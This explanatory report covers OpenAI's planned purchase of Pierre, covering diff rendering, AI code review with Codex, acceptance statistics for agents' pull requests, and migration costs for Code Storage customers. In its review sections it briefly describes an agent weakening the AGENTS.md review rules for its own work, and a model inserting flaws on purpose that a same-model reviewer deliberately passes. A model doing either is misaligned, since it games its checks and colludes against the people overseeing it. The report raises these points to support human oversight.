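An agent may change tens of thousands of lines at once, especially if it also generates tests and sample data. A web browser slows down if it has to create and position all those lines. Diffs has a component called CodeView that creates only the lines near the visible part of the page. amadeus (2026), in *On Rendering Diffs*, a post on Pierre's website, explains how it works:

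1. CodeView estimates the height of each file from its number of lines. If each line is 20 pixels high, a 10,000-line file is about 200,000 pixels high.
2. It uses these heights to find the files and lines that belong on screen. Saved checkpoints let it find a position deep in a long file without counting from the top.
3. It shows those lines as plain text, and background processes add the colors afterwards.
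4. It measures the real heights, corrects its estimates and adjusts the scroll position so that the line someone is reading doesn't jump.

Many such designs show a blank area after a fast scroll until the program catches up. CodeView instead keeps the last lines it drew at the edge of the window. Safari can still show blanks during very fast scrolling.

Pierre also reduced Diffs' memory use. When a program cuts one line out of a long text, the browser may keep the whole text in memory while the program uses that line. Copying each line separately lets the browser discard the original text. This cut memory use from 2.4 GB to about 1.15 GB for the diff between versions 6 and 7 of Linux, which contains more than 700 MB of text. Reading the diff also took about 80% less time. Pierre had an agent try out the changes, which took about an hour. Extremely long lines are still a problem because CodeView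 draws the whole line, even if most of it is off screen.

GitHub has done similar work. *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app* (Gimeno, 2026) describes a new diff view that can open a million-line pull request with hundreds of comments. But at 400 lines an hour, reading it would take one person 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. These tools help most when the reviewer can skip most of the diff, for example because a program generated it, and needs to find the few files that need review.

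### Watching a branch while the agent works

A reviewer can see an agent's changes while the agent is still working. In the app builder's login example, the backend can use Code Storage to compare `sessions/42` with `main`. Code Storage returns the changed files, the diff text and the number of lines added and removed, and the backend sends them to the user's browser.

The backend can keep the display current by checking the branch's latest hash every few seconds or by waiting for the webhook that Code Storage sends after a push. The Code Storage guide to live diffs advises reading the branch again after each webhook. If the agent saves commits B and C within a second and the webhook for B arrives last, a backend that relies on the webhook's contents would go back to showing B, while one that reads the branch would show C.

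If 200 people are watching, the backend can calculate the diff once and reuse it until the branch's hash changes. The guide suggests storing the diff under that hash. Adding the hash of `main` to the key is safer, because the diff depends on both versions.

A live diff can show early that an agent has misunderstood the task, so the user can stop the agent before it changes 50 files. The live diff is less suitable for approval because the code may change while someone is reading it. For approval, the backend can create a fixed link from two commit hashes.

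### Codex as a reviewer

Codex can review pull requests on GitHub, whoever wrote them. A person can request a review by writing `@codex review` in a comment, or a team can turn on automatic reviews. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains that Codex reads the diff and any review guidelines in `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for agents. A large project can have several of these files, and Codex applies the one closest to each changed file.

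Codex gives each problem it finds a priority from P0 (critical) to P3 (suggestion), according to *Codex CLI Automatic Code Review* (2026). On GitHub, it posts only P0 and P1 problems, as an ordinary review. The team can change the priorities in `AGENTS.md`, for instance to treat documentation typos as P1. If someone replies `@codex fix the P1 issue`, Codex starts a cloud task and can push a fix to the branch. The same reviewer works in the terminal, the desktop app and CI, according to *Four Surfaces, One Reviewer* (2026), so a developer can use it before opening a pull request.

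In July 2026, OpenAI added more detailed project rules for Codex's code reviews. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of a rename that would break another service, a risk that only a few experienced reviewers might know about. *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* reports that in OpenAI's own test, Codex found 58% of such problems without the rules and 98% with them. This improvement is limited to problems that someone has already written a rule for. An agent that can edit `AGENTS.md` might also weaken the rules for its own work, so a person should check any change to that file.

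### How accurate are AI reviewers?

An AI reviewer can raise false alarms and it can miss bugs, and reducing one often increases the other. Suppose two AI reviewers check 100 pull requests that contain 20 serious bugs:

| | Cautious reviewer | Eager reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 12 | 60 |
| Bugs found | 10 | 16 |
| False alarms | 2 | 44 |
| Bugs missed | 10 | 4 |

The eager reviewer finds more bugs, but almost three quarters of its comments are wrong, and developers may stop reading them. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose the cautious approach to keep developers' trust. By December 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day outside the company. Inside the company, developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz (2025) reported in a talk that it reviewed every internal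 pull request and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive.

These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure accuracy. An author may change correct code to satisfy a mistaken comment, or ignore a comment that is right. The figures also leave out bugs that the reviewer missed, because they only cover reactions to comments it made. A company could count missed bugs by planting known bugs in test pull requests, or by tracing failures in its product back to the reviews that should have caught them.

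OpenAI now relies more heavily on AI review. 龙 reports in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的* that every pull request in the company must go through an AI security scan, and those it flags can't be merged. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said on a podcast that the models are now superhuman at reviewing code for correctness and security. He said they follow several layers of dependencies to find errors that would take a person hours to locate.

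Models can be better than people at finding such errors but worse at other parts of a review. *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that CR-bench, a benchmark for AI reviewers, found gaps in how they review maintainability and conventions. For example, an agent might write a second function for checking passwords when the project already has one. The program works, but a developer who later updates only one of them creates a bug. The article recommends adding questions to `AGENTS.md`, such as whether a change could achieve the same result with a smaller interface.

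### What happens to agents' pull requests

Most of the evidence on agents' pull requests comes from AIDev, a dataset introduced in 2025 that covers five agents: Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Many studies use only the repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that this subset contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories.

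*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that in AIDev's original comparison, popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found a similar gap for Claude Code in a separate set of pull requests. Later studies of AIDev compared the agents with each other. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found the highest acceptance rate for Codex and the lowest for Copilot. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked only at closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars.

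| Study | Pull requests | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | Claude Code | 83.8% |
| | People | 91.0% |
| *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* | Codex | 83% |
| | Copilot | 45% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | All five agents, projects with at least 500 stars | 61% |
| A study cited in *VeeReview* | Agents' bug fixes | 54% |

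The rates differ so much partly because the studies include different projects and tasks, and partly because people use the agents differently. Developers who check an agent's work before opening a pull request can discard bad attempts, which then never appear in the data, but if an agent opens a pull request at the start of every task, the data includes all its failures. The gap between Codex and Copilot therefore doesn't necessarily show that Codex writes much better code. The figures are also old by AI standards. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* used a copy of AIDev downloaded in November 2025, so it doesn't cover the agents of 2026.

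Pull requests are often rejected for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that most of the rejected pull requests in a sample failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or builds or tests failed. Larger changes were less likely to be merged. Another study found that when reviewers left comments, the most common problem was code that didn't work properly. But most rejected pull requests had no comments on particular lines, so researchers often have to guess the reason. The many abandoned pull requests suggest that a shortage of reviewers lowers the acceptance rate as well as slowing reviews.

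Maintainers could once estimate a pull request's chances of acceptance from its size, its description and the author's record. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) questions whether this still works now that maintainers review agents' changes alongside people's. An agent can write a polished description for a bad change, and the record of the developer who started the agent may reveal little about the agent itself.

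In practice, agents already do much of the reviewing. Of the 33,596 pull requests in popular projects, about 13,000 had a recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted who took part:

| Reviewers | Pull requests | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Only agents | 7,625 | 59% |
| Both people and agents | 4,034 | 31% |
| Only people | 1,316 | 10% |

The paper gives the share for people and agents together as 40.34%, but its own count works out to 31%. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent rather than opinions about the code. Some pull requests without a recorded review may have been reviewed, because a maintainer can read the code and merge it without commenting.

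Review times were similar for pull requests from Claude Code and from people, and most in both groups were merged without a further commit. However, review time is a poor measure of effort. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, for example, counts the time from when a pull request is opened to when it is decided. A maintainer who merges a change after ten hours may have spent only five minutes reviewing it.

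Acceptance rates also don't measure code quality. If an agent's login fix contains a security hole that nobody notices, the pull request counts as a success. A better comparison would follow merged changes from agents and from people doing similar tasks, and count how many needed repairs over several months.

### Does the reviewer share the writer's blind spots?

According to Trębacz, the same Codex model wrote and reviewed code at OpenAI in late 2025. A model that misunderstands a request when writing code may repeat the mistake when reviewing it. If an agent repairs the login form by deleting spaces from passwords, as in the earlier example, a reviewer using the same model might accept the fix.

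Suppose 100 changes each contain a serious bug. If the reviewer misses 20% of the bugs, 20 get through. If the shared misunderstandings raise the miss rate to 60%, 60 get through, even though the reviewer may still miss only 20% in code written by people. A company could measure the effect by having two different models write code and review both their own work and each other's.

The reviewer has some advantages over the writer, even if they are the same model. It can start without the writer's conversation, and so without the writer's reasons for choosing a solution. It can also run the code and search the whole repository. OpenAI found that a reviewer with access to the repository did much better than one that saw only the diff. Repository access helps when the writer overlooked something elsewhere in the code, but it helps less when both misread the request.

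A reviewer model from another company may make different mistakes, although models trained on much of the same public code probably share some. Ordinary tests are useful because they don't depend on a model's output when they run. But if the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code, so a person who knows what the user wants should check what they cover.

Trębacz and colleagues also consider that a model might insert a flaw on purpose. A reviewer based on the same model might then deliberately let it through. OpenAI therefore treats code review as one of several safeguards, along with monitoring the model's reasoning and actions. Trębacz adds that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much. If they stop reading code that it has approved, the company will miss the same kinds of flaws that the reviewer does.

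### What Git contributes to a review

Git shows every reviewer the same starting version and the exact changes made to it. An agent might mention only the login form in its summary, but the diff also shows the line it changed in the deployment settings. The commit hash identifies the version that a person or agent approved.

Git also lets a developer revert a merge, which is easiest soon afterwards, because later changes may depend on the code. Reverting complicates a second attempt on the same branch, however. Suppose the company merges `agent/fix-login` with a regular merge, reverts it and asks the agent to correct one line. The agent adds a commit to the old branch, and the company merges it again. Git brings in only the new commit, because the earlier ones are already in the history of `main`, so most of the login fix will still be missing. To avoid this, the developer first has to revert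 the revert, or the agent has to start a new branch from `main` and make the changes again.

Git can't determine whether a change is right. The version that deletes spaces from passwords has an exact diff, merges cleanly and is easy to revert, but it weakens the login form until someone notices. Sottiaux expects AI to take over checks for correctness and security, and thinks people should focus on what a change is for and whether it is worth making, ideally before anyone writes the code. Someone using an app builder may not be able to read the diff, but they can still help review the change by trying the preview, for example by typing a password without its space.

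## What will OpenAI bring into Codex, and who is affected?

OpenAI hasn't named the Code Storage features it will add to Codex or given a date, so Codex users have little to decide yet. Companies that already store code with Pierre have more at stake, because some of them compete with Codex.

### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI made few firm commitments in its November 4, 2026 announcement. It will acquire Pierre if regulators approve and the deal meets the other usual closing conditions. Until then, the two companies remain separate. After closing, customers can keep using Code Storage while OpenAI works to bring the product's features into Codex. Pierre's open-source projects will stay open source, and OpenAI will contribute to them. Deutscher reported that OpenAI did not disclose the price.

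The deal was still awaiting approval on November 7, according to *GitHub不堪重负！OpenAI收购替代品，A社原地自研，马斯克也要搞* (听雨, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. No public report of a closing had appeared by early December. 吕 wrote that OpenAI had already built Code Storage into Codex, but so far it has built in only Trees and Diffs, the libraries that display files and changes.

OpenAI left several questions open:

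- **Features and timing.** OpenAI might bring over ephemeral branches, text search, token rules or the whole service.
- **The separate service.** OpenAI promised continued access during the integration work but set no end date. It could keep Code Storage for years or close it once Codex has the features.
- **Prices and contracts.** OpenAI did not commit to Pierre's current terms.
- **Pando.** OpenAI did not specify whether Code Storage will move to its own Git servers. OpenAI built Pando for one busy repository, so it would at least need something like Pierre's cold storage.

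### What the features could become in Codex

OpenAI's wording fits several plans, none of which it has announced. The most modest would be to store the unfinished work of Codex's own agents. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026), OpenAI wants to set the standard for software development "from the first branch an agent creates" to the code's release. It also wrote that the systems around Git have to change as more work happens in parallel.

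Both statements fit ephemeral branches well. Codex could use them for parallel attempts and to recover from failed containers, as the app builder does in the login-form example. It could then send only the chosen branch to GitHub. OpenAI could introduce this without asking users to move their repositories or pull requests.

Codex could also host repositories itself. Someone who asks it for a restaurant's booking page may not have a GitHub account, so Codex could create a repository in the background, as Lovable does for its users. OpenAI also wants developers and agents to take on their most ambitious projects in Codex. A professional team would need user accounts, pull requests and automated tests, which Code Storage lacks, so OpenAI would have to build them or connect Codex to services that have them.

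According to the announcement, OpenAI also wants to use Codex to connect the code that companies release with the decisions of the people who work there. Codex might therefore store the user's request, the agent's session and the reviewer's approval with each commit. Code Storage already supports Git notes, which could hold some of this.

Finally, OpenAI could keep selling storage to other developers through an API. That would take the least engineering, because Pierre already does it. But the announcement only weakly supports this possibility. OpenAI promised existing customers continued access and, as quoted by Deutscher, expects Pierre's team to help it "ship new products and platforms", but Codex is the only product it named as a destination for the features.

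One storage system could serve all these purposes. Storage for agent sessions seems the most likely first step, since it would improve Codex for people who plan to stay on GitHub.

### How Pierre fits with Astral and Ona

OpenAI also agreed to buy two other makers of developer tools for Codex in 2026:

| | Astral | Ona | Pierre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main products | uv, Ruff and ty, open-source tools for the Python programming language | Cloud environments in which agents work | Code Storage, Trees and Diffs |
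| What Codex gains | Faster ways to install libraries and find mistakes | A place for agents to keep working after the user closes the laptop | Storage for versions of the code, and more control over the tools that display changes |
| Status | Announced on March 19 | Closed on August 10 | Awaiting approval in early December |

Astral's tools help an agent check its own work. uv installs the libraries a project needs, Ruff finds common mistakes and tidies the code's layout, and ty catches type errors, such as passing text to a function that takes a number. Astral counts hundreds of millions of downloads of these tools a month. When OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase, it said it wanted Codex to take part in planning, testing and maintenance as well as generate code.

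Ona, formerly Gitpod, is a German company that moved developers' work environments into the cloud and later rebuilt its product around agents. Its agents can run inside a customer's own cloud account, so the customer controls the data, credentials and logs, while OpenAI supplies the model and coordinates the work. Ona reported that weekly agent sessions had grown thirteenfold since the start of the year, and that its customers included the oldest bank in the United States. The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Ona to run Codex agents inside the customer’s own cloud* interprets the purchase as an attempt to win the trust of large companies before Anthropic does.

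With all three, Codex could do most of a long task using tools that OpenAI owns. For example, a Codex agent that spent two days modernizing a company's Python software could run in an Ona environment, install libraries with uv, check its edits with Ruff and ty, and save each working version in Code Storage. The developer would read the result in Diffs.

A bank that chose Ona to keep its agents inside its own cloud may not want Code Storage to hold the resulting code on OpenAI's servers. Pierre offers large customers dedicated servers, but OpenAI has not said whether it will let them run Code Storage in their own cloud accounts.

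The earlier purchases are a poor guide to when the Pierre deal will close. On October 25, seven months after the Astral announcement, Astral's home page, *Next-gen Python tooling*, still had a banner reading "Astral to join OpenAI". Either that deal had not closed or the banner was out of date.

### Is OpenAI challenging GitHub?

Some observers called the deal a shot at GitHub, according to Deutscher. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, is also one of OpenAI's largest investors. 吕 reports that the industry sees the deal as a move into Microsoft's territory, but that OpenAI hasn't announced a direct competitor to GitHub.

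In March 2026, before the deal, The Information reported that OpenAI was developing an alternative to GitHub for its own use, after outages of a few minutes to a few hours had stopped its engineers from changing or sharing code. OpenAI was also discussing whether to offer the product to outside customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a GitHub competitor that could challenge its biggest investor*.

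That project was probably Pando, at least in part. But The Decoder described it as early-stage and probably several months from ready, whereas Pando began handling OpenAI's production traffic in April. Either the reporters' information was out of date or OpenAI was planning more than new Git servers.

Pierre's history is another reason to suspect that OpenAI may build a GitHub rival. Thornton, its co-founder, wrote on Hacker News that Pierre began as a direct competitor to GitHub, on the theory that such a company must build code storage, code review and CI. Pierre would bring OpenAI experience with storage and review, and OpenAI has the team from Cirrus Labs, which made Cirrus CI. OpenAI would then have people who have built all three parts Thornton listed, though it has announced no plan to combine their work.

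However, Codex depends on GitHub for its browser version and its automatic reviews. Pushing users to move their code off GitHub would make Codex less convenient for the teams OpenAI most wants to sell to. OpenAI also wrote that it wants to build on developers' existing Git workflows. By February 2026, Thornton himself had described Code Storage and GitHub as "very different products".

Cursor has gone further than OpenAI. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, and three days later Cursor opened an early test of its Git host, Origin. Teams can create a new project on Origin and push, review and merge code without using GitHub, according to 听雨. GitHub had an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes on the day Origin opened. It also had problems with Git operations on November 3 and with pull requests on November 4, the day OpenAI announced the Pierre deal.

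*OpenAI moves deeper into software infrastructure with Pierre acquisition plan* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a wider contest among AI companies to store, review and manage the code that agents write. For GitHub, the more likely danger is gradually losing new projects. A company with ten years of pull requests, permissions and automated tests on GitHub has strong reasons to stay, but someone who builds a first app in Codex might never need GitHub if Codex stored the app.

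The effect on Microsoft is mixed. If agents' unfinished branches stayed in Codex, demand on GitHub's overloaded servers would fall. As an investor, Microsoft would also benefit if the new features made OpenAI more valuable. But if new projects stayed in Codex permanently, GitHub would lose the chance to sell their owners anything else.

### Customers that compete with Codex

Pierre's customers face a more immediate conflict. The coding agent Amp competes directly with Codex. The app builders Lovable, Bolt and Anything also compete with it to some extent, because Codex can build apps. Parahelp, which makes customer-support agents, has less reason to worry.

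Pierre Computer Company launched Code Storage partly for companies that feared Microsoft would cut off GitHub's API. After the closing, a startup that moved to Pierre for that reason would depend on OpenAI, which sells its own coding agent, for code storage. If the startup also buys OpenAI's models, it would depend on OpenAI for both storage and models.

OpenAI would also learn about its competitors' businesses. Pierre's records of new repositories, which have peaked at 250 a second for Lovable, would show how fast a customer was growing, even if nobody at OpenAI looked at the customer's projects. Customers should check whether the limit on Pierre's use of stored content also covers usage records, and whether it will still apply after the sale.

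On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a Codex competitor, and proposed November 12 as the end date. The two companies had worked together for nearly four years. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but did not provide its newer models during that time.

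This is weak evidence that OpenAI would cut off Lovable or Amp. The decision concerned models rather than storage, and OpenAI's stated reason was Cursor's new owner, not competition with Codex. But it shows how quickly a company can lose an important supplier. OpenAI could cancel because the contract allowed it to do so after a change of ownership. Pierre is also changing owners, so Code Storage customers should check whether their own contracts give them a similar right.

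A shutdown may be a more realistic risk than a targeted cutoff. *Cirrus Labs to join OpenAI* (seekdeep, 2026), a Hacker News discussion from April 11, quotes the company's announcement that Cirrus CI would shut down on June 1. Customers who learned of this from the discussion had about seven weeks to move. One participant said OpenAI was acquiring talent rather than a product. OpenAI has at least promised that Code Storage will remain available after the Code Storage deal closes, and it wants the features as well as the team.

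Companies that use only Trees or Diffs are safer than Code Storage customers. After the Astral announcement, Willison pointed out that OpenAI had little record of maintaining open-source projects it acquired. He also quoted a reply, apparently from Astral's team, that in the worst case users could "fork and move on", meaning copy the source code and maintain it independently. Users of Trees and Diffs can do the same if they dislike OpenAI's changes, but customers of Code Storage can't, because it is a service that runs on Pierre's computers.

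Deutscher and 吕 quote no customers in their reports on the deal, so they don't show whether any plan to leave.

### What a departing customer can take

Code Storage holds ordinary Git repositories, so a customer can copy one to another host with two commands, `git clone --mirror` and `git push --mirror`. The commits keep their hashes. If the customer's database records that session 42 ended at a certain commit, that record remains correct after the move. The software built around the repositories is harder to replace:

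| What the customer uses | What it can take | What it has to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Commits, branches and tags | Every commit that a ref can reach | Stored addresses and repository identifiers |
| Ephemeral branches | Their commits, if it copies them separately or promotes them first | A way to keep unfinished work apart from normal branches |
| Git LFS files | The files, through a separate download | Storage for large files at the new host |
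| Token rules | Nothing | Equivalent limits in the new host's format |
| SDK and API calls | Nothing | The code that creates commits, requests diffs and merges branches |
| Webhooks and GitHub sync | Nothing | New connections to its own software and to GitHub |

Ephemeral branches have their own address, so a copy made from the repository's normal address may not include them. At the new host, the customer could replace them with ordinary branches under `sessions/`, but would have to keep those branches out of any sync with GitHub.

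Token rules take more planning. GitHub attaches branch rules to the repository instead of the token, so two agents that had different permissions in one repository might need separate GitHub accounts, or the backend might have to push for them.

The most dangerous differences can go unnoticed in the SDK calls. If the replacement code leaves out the expected-commit check, for example, the program may pass every test with one agent but overwrite work when two save at once. A customer can make a later move easier by putting all its Code Storage calls in one small part of its software, so the rest doesn't depend on Pierre's functions.

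At 8 million a week, Lovable would create about 200 million repositories in six months. Copying them to a new host at 100 a second without interruption would take 23 days, during which Lovable would create about 26 million more. It would therefore have to send new projects to the new host first, then move the idle repositories, and finally move the active ones, briefly pausing writes to each.

Leaving also costs money. Copying a million projects of 100 MB each would cost $15,000 at Pierre's price for outbound data. If Code Storage treats the copying as an ordinary read, it would also move every project into hot storage for a week, adding $84,000. The customer can avoid most of the second charge by deleting each project from Code Storage immediately after checking the copy. Large customers can try to negotiate free exports and a long notice period. The month-end cancellation in Pierre's standard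 terms would leave too little time for a move like Lovable's.
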